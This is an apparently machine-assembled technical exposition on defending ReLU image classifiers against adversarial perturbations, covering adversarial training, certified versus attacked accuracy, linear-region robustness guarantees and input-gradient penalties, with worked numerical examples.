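# Regularisation of ReLU Networks as a Defence against Adversarial Perturbation

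## ReLU classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the two measures of robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the output wrong. In image classification, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, so that training favours models with a desired property. Here, that property is that the model's decision stays the same throughout a small ball around each input. The models are ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network. They are piecewise linear, which makes it possible to compute, and sometimes to prove, how far an input is from a change of decision.

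### The classifier and the threat model

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, adds an offset vector b, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. The last step applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), to each entry. A hidden neuron together with its ReLU is a *unit*, and the unit is active when the input to its ReLU is positive. The final layer has no ReLU. It outputs one number per class, f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the classifier picks the class with the largest number. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses the fact that the network is piecewise affine, meaning that the input space divides into polytopes and the network is a single affine function on each.

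The *margin* at an input x with correct class y is f_y(x) minus the largest output for any other class. A positive margin means a correct decision.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can do. Here the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can replace x with any x + δ for which ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. These inputs form the *perturbation set* with radius ε and norm p. The three norms that matter are l∞, the largest absolute value of any entry of δ; l2, the Euclidean length of δ; and l1, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. When pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the perturbed values must also stay in that range, and a common choice is l∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A classifier is robust at x if it gives the correct class on the whole perturbation set.

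The l∞ ball is only a proxy for the set of images that look the same to a person. Rotating an image slightly usually moves it outside the ball, and robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to the rotation.

### How far a linear classifier is from changing its mind

For a linear classifier f(x) = Wx + b the smallest successful perturbation has a closed form. Take the correct class y and one rival s, and write w for the difference of their weight vectors, w_y − w_s. Let m = f_y(x) − f_s(x), which is positive. A perturbation δ changes this difference to m + w·δ, so the rival catches up once w·δ ≤ −m. Hölder's inequality limits how negative w·δ can get:

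|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm q is the *dual norm* of p. The dual of l∞ is l1, the dual of l1 is l∞, and l2 is its own dual. Some δ always attains equality, so the smallest perturbation that brings the rival level has size

‖δ‖_p = m / ‖w‖_q,

and the distance to the decision boundary is the least of these values over all rivals (leaving aside the limits at 0 and 1). Under l∞ the worst δ moves every entry by the same amount, against the sign of its weight. Under l2 it points straight along −w.

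An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. Suppose every entry of w is +0.01 or −0.01 and the margin is 0.9. Then ‖w‖₁ = 30.72, and an l∞ perturbation of 0.9/30.72 ≈ 0.029 is enough to remove the margin. This is about 7.5/255, which is inside the usual radius. With the same weights and margin but only 30 inputs, the attacker would have to move each input by 3.0, three times the whole range from black to white. Random noise is also much less effective than a deliberate attack. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 0.029 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 0.016, which is smaller than the deliberate shift by a factor of √3,072 ≈ 55.

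Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tried it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after an l∞ perturbation of 0.25. (A radius of 0.25 sounds large, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.)

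The example assumes that the margin stays fixed as the dimension grows. If every pixel had the same sign as its weight, the margin would grow as fast as ‖w‖₁ and the attacker would gain nothing from the added dimensions. If the signs match only about half the time, the terms of w·x largely cancel and the margin grows only like the square root of the dimension.

### Vulnerability without bad training

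Theorems about networks with random weights count against the idea that adversarial perturbations result from bad training. For a linear function whose weight vector points in a random direction in d dimensions, the output is typically around ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂/√d, so by the formula above a perturbation of length about ‖x‖₂/√d flips its sign. Daniely and Schacham, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), proved a comparable result for fully connected ReLU networks whose layers narrow quickly. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), extended it to a wide range of widths and explained it by showing that the random network is very close to linear near a given input. They also showed that the result fails when depth grows polynomially with the input dimension, because the random network then computes a nearly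 constant function, which has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same weights at every position of the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) settled much of the convolutional case. For a fixed input with entries of at most 1 in absolute value and randomly drawn weights, one gradient step of bounded Euclidean length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. When most entries of the input are well away from zero, that length is of order ‖x‖₂/√d, where d is the full input dimension, and essentially no smaller perturbation can change the sign.

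The proof has the shape of the linear calculation. With high probability the output at x is at most some constant a, and the gradient there has length at least C. Within a radius of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill over that radius lowers the output by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, more than the a needed to cross zero. (A single large step takes a slightly longer argument.)

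The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The network has a fixed number of convolutional layers and one final linear output, whose sign is the decision. The constants depend on the depth.
- All weights are independent Gaussian draws at the usual initial scale, with variance 1 over the number of input channels in each convolutional layer.
- The number of channels does not grow much from one layer to the next, never exceeds the number of positions, and is at least a constant times the logarithm of that number. This includes the input, so an ordinary colour image, with three channels, does not meet the condition.
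- The activation function is zero at zero, has bounded first and second derivatives, and is never nearly flat at both r and −r.

The last assumption excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) already gives a partial result for ReLU at any constant depth, again with many channels. It proves that a perturbation exists but gives no method for finding it, and its bound on the distance is weaker.

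Results for random weights may not carry over to deployed networks, which are trained. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) acknowledges this and studies trained networks with one hidden layer. In the settings it analyses, gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps) converges to a non-robust ReLU network even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. So vulnerability is present before training, and in at least some provable cases ordinary training does not remove it.

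It is less clear whether near-linearity also explains the weakness of trained deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that inputs and their one-step adversarial versions usually lie in different linear regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more region boundaries than a random one. The paper concludes that the linear explanation is false. That seems too strong, since a path can cross many boundaries while the slope barely changes, as happens in the random networks of Bartlett and colleagues. But the crossings do mean that the slope at the input alone may be a poor guide to what happens at the edge of the perturbation set.

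### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is to train on the perturbed inputs. For logistic regression with labels y = ±1 the worst case is exactly computable. The attacker lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, and the training loss becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

A penalty on the dual norm of the weights now appears inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its effect fades once the margin is large enough, whereas an ordinary l1 penalty added outside the loss continues to act. They saw this difference when training networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks trained well on adversarial inputs with ε = 0.25, but an l1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left more than 5% error on the training set.

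For a deep network no such formula exists. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. They approximate the inner part by projected gradient descent (PGD), which in the l∞ case runs as follows for each training input:

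1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every entry of the input by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raises the loss.
4. Project back: clip every entry to within ε of its original value, and to the range of valid pixels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights using the loss at the final point.

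On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Each weight update needs seven extra gradient computations. Training therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual, and much of the appeal of penalties is that they avoid this. Taking a single step of size ε, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), requires less computation but failed at large radii. The network learned to handle the narrow set of points that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

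Step 5 has a theoretical gap. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid descent direction for the inner maximum, but the theorem assumes a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximiser. ReLU makes the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD only approximates the maximiser. The empirical evidence that the method works anyway is that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. The method also needs large networks, since small ones trained against PGD on MNIST ended up predicting the same class for every input.

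In 2017 the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. These accuracies have risen since, but robust models still tend to be less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten public CIFAR-10 models with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at radius 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) tested a different selection with the standard attack suite AutoAttack and found 27–64% robust accuracy and 82–94% clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy persisted when it compared robust and ordinary models of the same architecture. Adversarial training is the baseline for any regularisation penalty, which has to match its robustness, come close with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, or offer something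 it lacks, such as a proof of robustness.

### The general form of a penalty

Every scheme of regularisation considered here minimises an objective of the form

(1/n) Σ [ L(f(x_i), y_i) + λ R(f, x_i) ],

where the sum runs over the n training inputs, L is the ordinary loss (usually cross-entropy), R is the penalty and λ ≥ 0 its weight. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, clean accuracy generally falls, and a very large λ pushes the network towards a constant function, perfectly robust and useless.

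The linear formula m/‖w‖_q suggests what R should do, namely keep the slope small relative to the margin. The complication is that a ReLU network's slope changes from one linear region to the next. Penalties can constrain five things:

- the slope of the loss or the outputs at the training input itself;
- the departure from linearity inside the perturbation set, so that the slope at the input remains informative further out;
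- the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change anywhere, or anywhere in a given ball;
- the position of the linear regions, by pushing their boundaries away from the training inputs;
- computed bounds on the outputs over the whole perturbation set.

Some schemes combine two of these, and several add adversarial training on top.

### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

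A network's *true robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly at every point in their perturbation sets. This is usually infeasible to compute for networks of practical size, so researchers report a lower and an upper bound instead.

*Attacked accuracy* is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a given attack. It can overstate robustness but not understate it, because a successful attack proves that a misclassified point exists, while a failed attack may have missed one. At radius 0.3, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. The first figure therefore overstated the network's robustness by at least 3.9 percentage points. The overstatement can be far larger under gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless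 to the attacker but adversarial inputs still exist.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs proved robust, which is a lower bound on the true share of robust inputs. Most proofs use an enlarged set of outputs that is easier to compute than the real one. If the enlarged set contains no wrong decision, the input is robust. If it does contain one, the input may still be robust, because the wrong decision may come from an output that no real input produces. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe a similar difference in training, where PGD underestimates the worst-case loss and certified training minimises an overestimate of it.

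So, for one network, one test set and one perturbation set,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 40 of those, and a verifier proves 30 safe. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 50%, and the 20-point gap consists of images that the attack failed to break and the verifier failed to prove safe. Croce and colleagues found that networks with adversarial training alone, though hard to attack, often have no useful certificate. Such a network can have high accuracy under attack and certified accuracy near zero, and neither figure alone shows which is closer to the true robust accuracy.

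Closing the gap exactly is hard in a precise sense. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof had flaws, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired it. (Strictly, the NP-complete task is finding a counterexample. Proving that none exists is its complement, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) accordingly classes it as coNP-complete.)

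The upper half of the argument also shows how exact methods work. If we guess whether each unit is active, the network becomes affine, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ guesses, so complete verifiers, programs that always settle the question given enough time, are designed to avoid checking them all.

To prove NP-hardness, Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and two units compute its distance from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. Each clause becomes one unit that subtracts from the output unless the clause holds. With n variables, the output can reach n/2 if and only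 if the formula has a solution. The network has a single hidden layer, and its input box is an l∞ ball of radius ½ around the midpoint, so the problem remains hard in the worst case even for a shallow network and a simple perturbation set.

Limiting the number of input dimensions does not make the problem easy either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that the exponent in the running time must grow with the dimension. It also concluded that enumerating all linear regions is essentially the best possible method, but only by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that achieves such a running time. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila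 důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean has verified a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Faster exact methods may therefore exist. The NP-completeness result stands, since P versus NP remains open.

An input is hard to verify when it has many *unstable units*, which are active for some points of the perturbation set and inactive for others. The state of a unit known to be stable doesn't have to be guessed, so k unstable units leave at most 2ᵏ linear programs for each rival class, regardless of the network's size. A penalty that lowers k can raise certified accuracy without changing the true robust accuracy.

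## Working out the linear region around an input

Verifying a whole perturbation set is hard because units can switch on or off within it, but at a single input, one forward pass shows which units are active. The list of which units are active and which are inactive is the input's *activation pattern*. It determines the affine function that the network computes around the input and the polytope on which that function holds.

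### The affine map of every layer

Let W_l and b_l be the weights and offsets of layer l, and let h_l be the vector that enters the layer's ReLUs. Then h₁ = W₁x + b₁, and each later layer computes h_l = W_l ReLU(h_{l−1}) + b_l. Now fix x, and let S_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit of layer l and a 0 for every inactive one. At x, ReLU(h_l) equals S_l h_l, so every layer is an affine function of the input,

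h_l = V_l x + a_l,

and its coefficients follow from those of the layer before:

- V₁ = W₁ and a₁ = b₁;
- V_l = W_l S_{l−1} V_{l−1} and a_l = W_l S_{l−1} a_{l−1} + b_l.

The same rule applies to the final layer, which gives the class outputs. Each row of V_l is the gradient of one unit's input with respect to x.

Convolutions, average pooling and residual connections are also affine, so they fit the same scheme. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also includes batch normalisation, which becomes affine once training ends and its statistics are frozen. For max-pooling, the pattern must also record which entry of each pool is the largest.

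### The region and the two distances

Number the hidden units of all layers from 1 to N, and write the input of unit j as z_j(x) = v_j·x + a_j, where v_j is its row of V_l and a_j its entry of a_l. Let s_j be +1 if the unit is active at x and −1 if it is inactive. The linear region around x consists of the points x′ for which

s_j (v_j·x′ + a_j) ≥ 0 for every hidden unit j.

In the first layer, this condition means that each unit keeps its state. If it holds, the second layer's inputs at x′ follow the same affine formula as at x, so the condition means the same there, and so on through the network. Each condition confines x′ to one side of a hyperplane, so the region is an intersection of N half-spaces and is therefore convex. Croce and colleagues derived this description, as did Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) independently in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*.

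By Hölder's inequality, as for the linear classifier, the distance from x to the hyperplane of unit j is |z_j(x)| / ‖v_j‖_q. The *region distance* is the smallest of these:

d_R = min over j of |z_j(x)| / ‖v_j‖_q.

Some of the N hyperplanes may never touch the region, but the nearest one always does, so d_R really is the distance to the region's edge. (A unit with v_j = 0 has no hyperplane and drops out.)

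The *decision distance* applies the linear formula to the affine function that holds at x. With y the correct class, s a rival and v_y, v_s the corresponding rows of the final layer's V,

d_D = min over s ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖v_y − v_s‖_q.

It is negative when the network misclassifies x.

Crossing a hyperplane leaves the network's affine function unchanged if every path from the switching unit to the outputs passes through an inactive unit. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, exclude such cases by assuming that neighbouring regions always have different slopes. These cases do not invalidate a robustness guarantee, since they can only make d_R smaller than necessary.

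### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs and two hidden units:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1
z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5
margin = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The class outputs are ReLU(z₁) for the correct class and ReLU(z₂) for its only rival, and the inputs can be any real numbers. The network has four linear regions:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Margin | Gradient of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5 | (1, 2) |
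| active | inactive | 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (2, 1) |
| inactive | active | −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | (−1, 1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | (0, 0) |

At the input (1, 0.2), z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = 0.3, so both units are active and the margin is 0.9. Under l∞ the dual norm is l1, which gives these distances:

- unit 1: 1.2 / (2 + 1) = 0.40
- unit 2: 0.3 / (1 + 1) = 0.15
- decision: 0.9 / (1 + 2) = 0.30

The region distance is 0.15. Under l2 the same three distances are about 0.54, 0.21 and 0.40.

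### The guarantee and its proof

Croce and colleagues proved the following for any correctly classified input x and any l_p norm with p ≥ 1:

- If d_D ≤ d_R, the smallest adversarial perturbation has size exactly d_D.
- If d_R < d_D, the smallest adversarial perturbation has size at least d_R.

Every hyperplane is at least d_R away from x, so the closed ball of radius d_R around x lies inside the linear region, and the network equals its affine function there. The affine function's decision does not change at any distance below d_D. The network's decision therefore does not change at any distance below the smaller of d_R and d_D, which proves the case d_R < d_D. If d_D ≤ d_R, the nearest point on the affine function's decision boundary also lies in the ball. The network and the affine function agree at that point, so the rival class's score equals the predicted class's score there, and no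 smaller perturbation can make the scores equal.

*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) restates the theorem to cover misclassified inputs, whose robustness is zero.

When d_R is smaller than d_D, d_D is only an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The boundary point used to compute d_D may lie outside the region, where the network computes a different affine function. If a unit switches on just past the region's edge and sharply reduces the margin, the real decision boundary can be much closer than d_D.

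For the small network, the theorem guarantees a radius of only 0.15. The true radius is 0.30, as we can check by cases. Suppose the attacker moves each input by at most r, with r < 0.30. Then z₁ falls by at most 3r, which is less than 0.9, so z₁ stays above 0.3 and unit 1 stays active. Two cases remain:

- If unit 2 is active, the margin is x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5. It also falls by at most 3r from 0.9, so it stays positive.
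- If unit 2 is inactive, the margin equals z₁, which is above 0.3.

No perturbation smaller than 0.30 succeeds. Subtracting 0.30 from both inputs gives (0.7, −0.1), where z₁ = z₂ = 0.3 and the margin is zero. Any further step in that direction makes the margin negative.

The guaranteed radius is half the true radius because the shortest path out of the region does not help the attacker. That path leads to (0.85, 0.35), where unit 2 switches off and the margin has risen to 1.05. The attacker's best direction lowers both inputs equally, which keeps z₂ unchanged and never leaves the region.

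Croce and colleagues automate this kind of check. Their method crosses the nearest hyperplane, flips the state of the corresponding unit and recomputes the distances in the neighbouring region, for up to five neighbours. Tighter certificates require other methods.

Limits on the inputs can also enlarge the guarantee. If both inputs of the small network had to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker could not reach (0.7, −0.1). The nearest point where the rival class's score equals that of the predicted class would be (0.5, 0), at distance 0.50. The distance to a hyperplane within such a box has no closed formula, but it can be found by solving a one-dimensional convex problem, and only for the few nearest hyperplanes is this necessary. The box raised the lower bounds of Croce and colleagues by 20% on average.

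A guarantee for two norms can also cover those between them. Let ρ₁ be the smaller of d_R and d_D under l1, and ρ_∞ the same under l∞. The balls with these radii lie inside the linear region. The region is convex, so it also contains their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing both balls. The affine function keeps its decision on both balls, and therefore on the hull. Croce and Hein used this to derive a radius for every intermediate norm. For l2 it is √(ρ₁ρ_∞) when ρ₁/ρ_∞ is a whole number, and other ratios need a slightly longer formula. With 3,072 input dimensions, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ_∞ = 0.01, the guaranteed l2 radius is 0.1, whereas the standard inequalities between norms give only 0.018.

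### What the computation costs

One ordinary forward pass gives the activation pattern and all the values z_j(x). The decision distance requires the gradients of the K class outputs, which take K backward passes. The region distance takes the most computation because it requires the gradient of every hidden unit.

Croce and colleagues describe the overhead as small compared with evaluating the network. That is fair for a network with one hidden layer, where v_j is a row of W₁ and its norm is the same for every input. But in a deeper network, V_{l−1} has one column for each of the d input dimensions, so multiplying it by W_l takes about d times as much arithmetic as a forward pass through that layer.

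Lee and colleagues save time by running this work in parallel. They freeze the activation pattern, which makes the network affine everywhere, and feed it the zero vector and the d unit vectors. Subtracting the result for the zero vector from the result for the k-th unit vector gives the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to input k. The d + 1 forward passes can all run at once if there is enough memory.

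They timed this on a fully connected MNIST network with four hidden layers of 300 units. An ordinary training step took about 1.3 milliseconds. A step that used the gradients of all 1,200 hidden units took 312 milliseconds with a separate backward pass for each unit, and 27 milliseconds with parallel forward passes. For colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, which have about 270,000 input dimensions, they judged the exact region distance impractical to compute without a cluster of graphics processors.

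The choice of norm hardly affects the amount of computation. Even for l∞, whose ball in d dimensions has 2^d corners, the dual-norm formula makes it unnecessary to check them. The region around a given input follows directly from its activation pattern, so no search is needed. Listing all the regions in a part of the input space, as Wei and colleagues do, requires solving many linear programs.

### Why the guarantee is weak for ordinary networks

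The region distance is the minimum of N distances, one for each hidden unit. If these distances are spread over values of order 1, the smallest will typically be of order 1/N, so adding units shrinks the regions even if no single unit has much effect.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the average l2 region distance is at least a constant divided by N for fully connected networks with random weights and offsets. The constant is smaller when the units' gradients are large or their offsets are concentrated around the same value. This is only a lower bound, but experiments on MNIST found that the distances really are this small, with the average staying roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. The experiments measured distances from random points, but training and test images gave similar results.

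Lee and colleagues' measurements agree with Hanin and Rolnick's range, which is about 0.0003 to 0.0013 for the ordinarily trained network that Lee and colleagues used, with its 1,200 hidden units. The median l2 region distance on the test images was about 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region. Croce and colleagues tested MNIST networks at an l2 radius of 0.3, about 500 times the median distance that Lee and colleagues measured.

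The exact case of the theorem rarely applies because it requires the decision boundary to be closer to the input than any of the N hyperplanes. In an ordinary network, this means that the input lies almost on the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues counted the test images for which they could establish the exact l2 radius in ordinarily trained networks. The fully connected networks had 1,024 hidden units, either in one layer or spread over ten.

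| Test set | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | 1.12% | 0.14% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.37% | 0.04% | 0% |

For MNIST, 0.02% is two images out of 10,000. (A regulariser that enlarges both distances during training can raise these shares considerably.)

These results show that the guarantee is weak, and they do not show that the networks are, since a decision can survive many crossings.

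Region sizes also depend on how long training lasts. Hanin and Rolnick saw the average distance grow early in training and then shrink, and *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same pattern over 20 passes through the data. Much longer training can reverse the shrinkage. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk found in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) that region boundaries eventually move away from the training inputs and gather near the decision boundary. In one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and had nearly reached clean accuracy after 200,000. They did not see the effect in networks with batch normalisation.

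Gradient masking may inflate the robustness in these experiments, since a network trained for so long can have loss gradients too close to zero to guide PGD well. Patel and Montúfar offer some theoretical support for a link by bounding the average gradient of the output over the data in terms of the density of region boundaries there. But the bound also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the later layers, which change during training, and they caution that it may not fully explain the relationship.

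### Stable derivatives, small derivatives and stable decisions

A large linear region means that the network's derivatives are *stable*, that is, constant over a large neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues pursue this property for its own sake, because people use derivatives to explain a network's predictions. It is easy to confuse with having small derivatives, or with keeping the same decision, but none of these properties implies another:

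- A linear classifier has perfectly stable derivatives and an infinite region distance. Yet the 3,072-input example with weights of ±0.01 changes its decision after a perturbation of 0.029.
- A derivative can be small at the input and large just beyond it. With a single input t, the margin 1 − ReLU(100t − 1) has slope zero at t = 0, but it reaches zero at t = 0.02.
- A decision can be stable while the derivatives are not. In the small network, the gradient of the margin at (1, 0.2) can jump from (1, 2) to (2, 1) after a perturbation of just over 0.15, but the decision holds up to 0.30.
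- A decision can also be stable while the derivatives are large. Multiplying all class outputs by 100 multiplies every derivative by 100 and changes no decision.

The linear-region guarantee is that the network's decision cannot change within radius r of an input if the derivatives are constant within that radius and the margin over each rival class exceeds r times the dual norm of that margin's gradient. Multiplying the outputs by 100 does not affect this test, because it scales the margin and its gradient equally.

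Lee and colleagues also found that the gradient in a large network can change without changing the predicted label. For each of 1,024 photographs from Caltech-256, a set of images in 256 classes, they used a genetic algorithm to find the point within an l∞ radius of 8/256 where the gradient differed most from the gradient at the original image. In the ordinarily trained network, only 42 of these points had a different predicted label from the original image. An attack aimed at the label could well have succeeded on many more, because the search targeted changes in the gradient.

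## Penalising the input gradient

A linear classifier is robust when its slope is small relative to its margin. The most direct way to apply this to a deep network is to penalise the slope of the loss with respect to each training input. One backward pass computes that slope exactly, however many units the network has, so training doesn't require generating attacks or searching for region boundaries.

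### From the worst-case loss to a penalty

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at x with the label held fixed, and let g be its gradient with respect to x. For small δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly ℓ(x) + g·δ. Hölder's inequality gives the largest value of that expression on the perturbation set:

max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_q.

Adding ε‖g‖_q to the loss therefore approximates adversarial training without running an attack. In the general objective, R is the dual norm of the loss gradient g, and λ = ε. For l∞ perturbations, R is the l1 norm of g.

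For logistic regression, the exact worst-case perturbation subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin m inside the loss. The first-order approximation instead adds ε‖w‖₁ / (1 + e^m) to the original loss, and this penalty is close to zero when the margin is large.

Many implementations square the norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive the square by giving the attacker a cost in place of a fixed radius. Suppose a perturbation of size t costs t²/(2τ). To first order it raises the loss by at most t‖g‖_q, so the attacker's best size is τ‖g‖_q and the net gain is τ‖g‖_q²/2. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds C, the gain is at most τ‖g‖_q² / (2(1 − τC)), provided τ < 1/C. But this bound assumes a twice-differentiable network. A ReLU network has a kink at every region boundary, where no finite C exists, so the bound does not cover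 it. (For the unsquared norm, their paper prints the factor as one over the radius. It should be the radius.)

### Double backpropagation and its alternatives

The penalty is older than adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s to improve generalisation, and called the training method double backpropagation. One step runs as follows:

1. Run the network on x and compute the loss.
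2. Backpropagate to the input to obtain g, and keep a record of this computation.
3. Add λ times the norm of g to the loss.
4. Backpropagate the sum to the weights. This pass runs back through step 2 as well as step 1, so it needs second derivatives.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the squared l2 gradient penalty as a defence. It slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, whereas their one-step adversarial training roughly tripled it. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. At large perturbation radii, the gradient-penalised networks resisted adversarial images made for other networks better than adversarially trained networks did, but they looked vulnerable to images made from their own gradients. They also chose λ by accuracy on transferred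 one-step examples. Their results therefore support robustness to a weaker attacker than one who knows the weights.

Finlay and Oberman avoid second derivatives by measuring the slope with a finite difference:

1. Compute g and divide it by its l2 length to get a direction d.
2. Treat d as a constant and evaluate the loss at x + hd, with h = 0.01.
3. Penalise ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)², which approximates ‖g‖₂².
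4. Backpropagate to the weights in the ordinary way.

Treating d as a constant introduces no first-order error, because d is already the direction of steepest increase. For l∞ robustness, d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of inputs. The penalty then approximates ‖g‖₁²/N, so a value of λ chosen for an exact squared l1 penalty must be multiplied by N (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

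A Jacobian penalty penalises the gradients of the network's outputs instead of the gradient of the loss. The Jacobian J has one row per class, holding the gradient of that class's output with respect to the input, and the usual penalty is the sum of its squared entries, ‖J‖_F². With K classes, computing this exactly takes K backward passes. A random unit vector v gives an estimate in one pass, since K‖Jᵀv‖₂² equals ‖J‖_F² on average. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reports that an efficient implementation widens classification margins and improves robustness. The cross-Lipschitz penalty is a variant that acts on differences between rows of J, which targets the decision more directly because only differences between outputs affect it.

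For cross-entropy, the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input is related to the Jacobian J of the logits by g = Jᵀ(p − e), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. So g can be small because J is small or because p is close to e.

### Why ReLU is a special difficulty

The penalty depends on the weights in two ways. Changing a weight alters the slopes inside the current linear region, and it also moves the region boundaries, which can put the input in a different region with a different slope. Backpropagation accounts only for the change within the region, because the second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at zero, where it does not exist and software sets it to zero.

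The small network from the previous section shows the omission. The input of unit 1 is z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − b, with b = 1 as before. At (1, 0.2), unit 1 is active when b < 2.2, and the margin's gradient is (1, 2), with l1 norm 3. When b > 2.2, the unit is inactive and the gradient is (−1, 1), with l1 norm 2. A penalty on the margin's slope is therefore a step function of b. Its derivative is zero on both sides of b = 2.2, so it provides no information about the jump for gradient descent to use.

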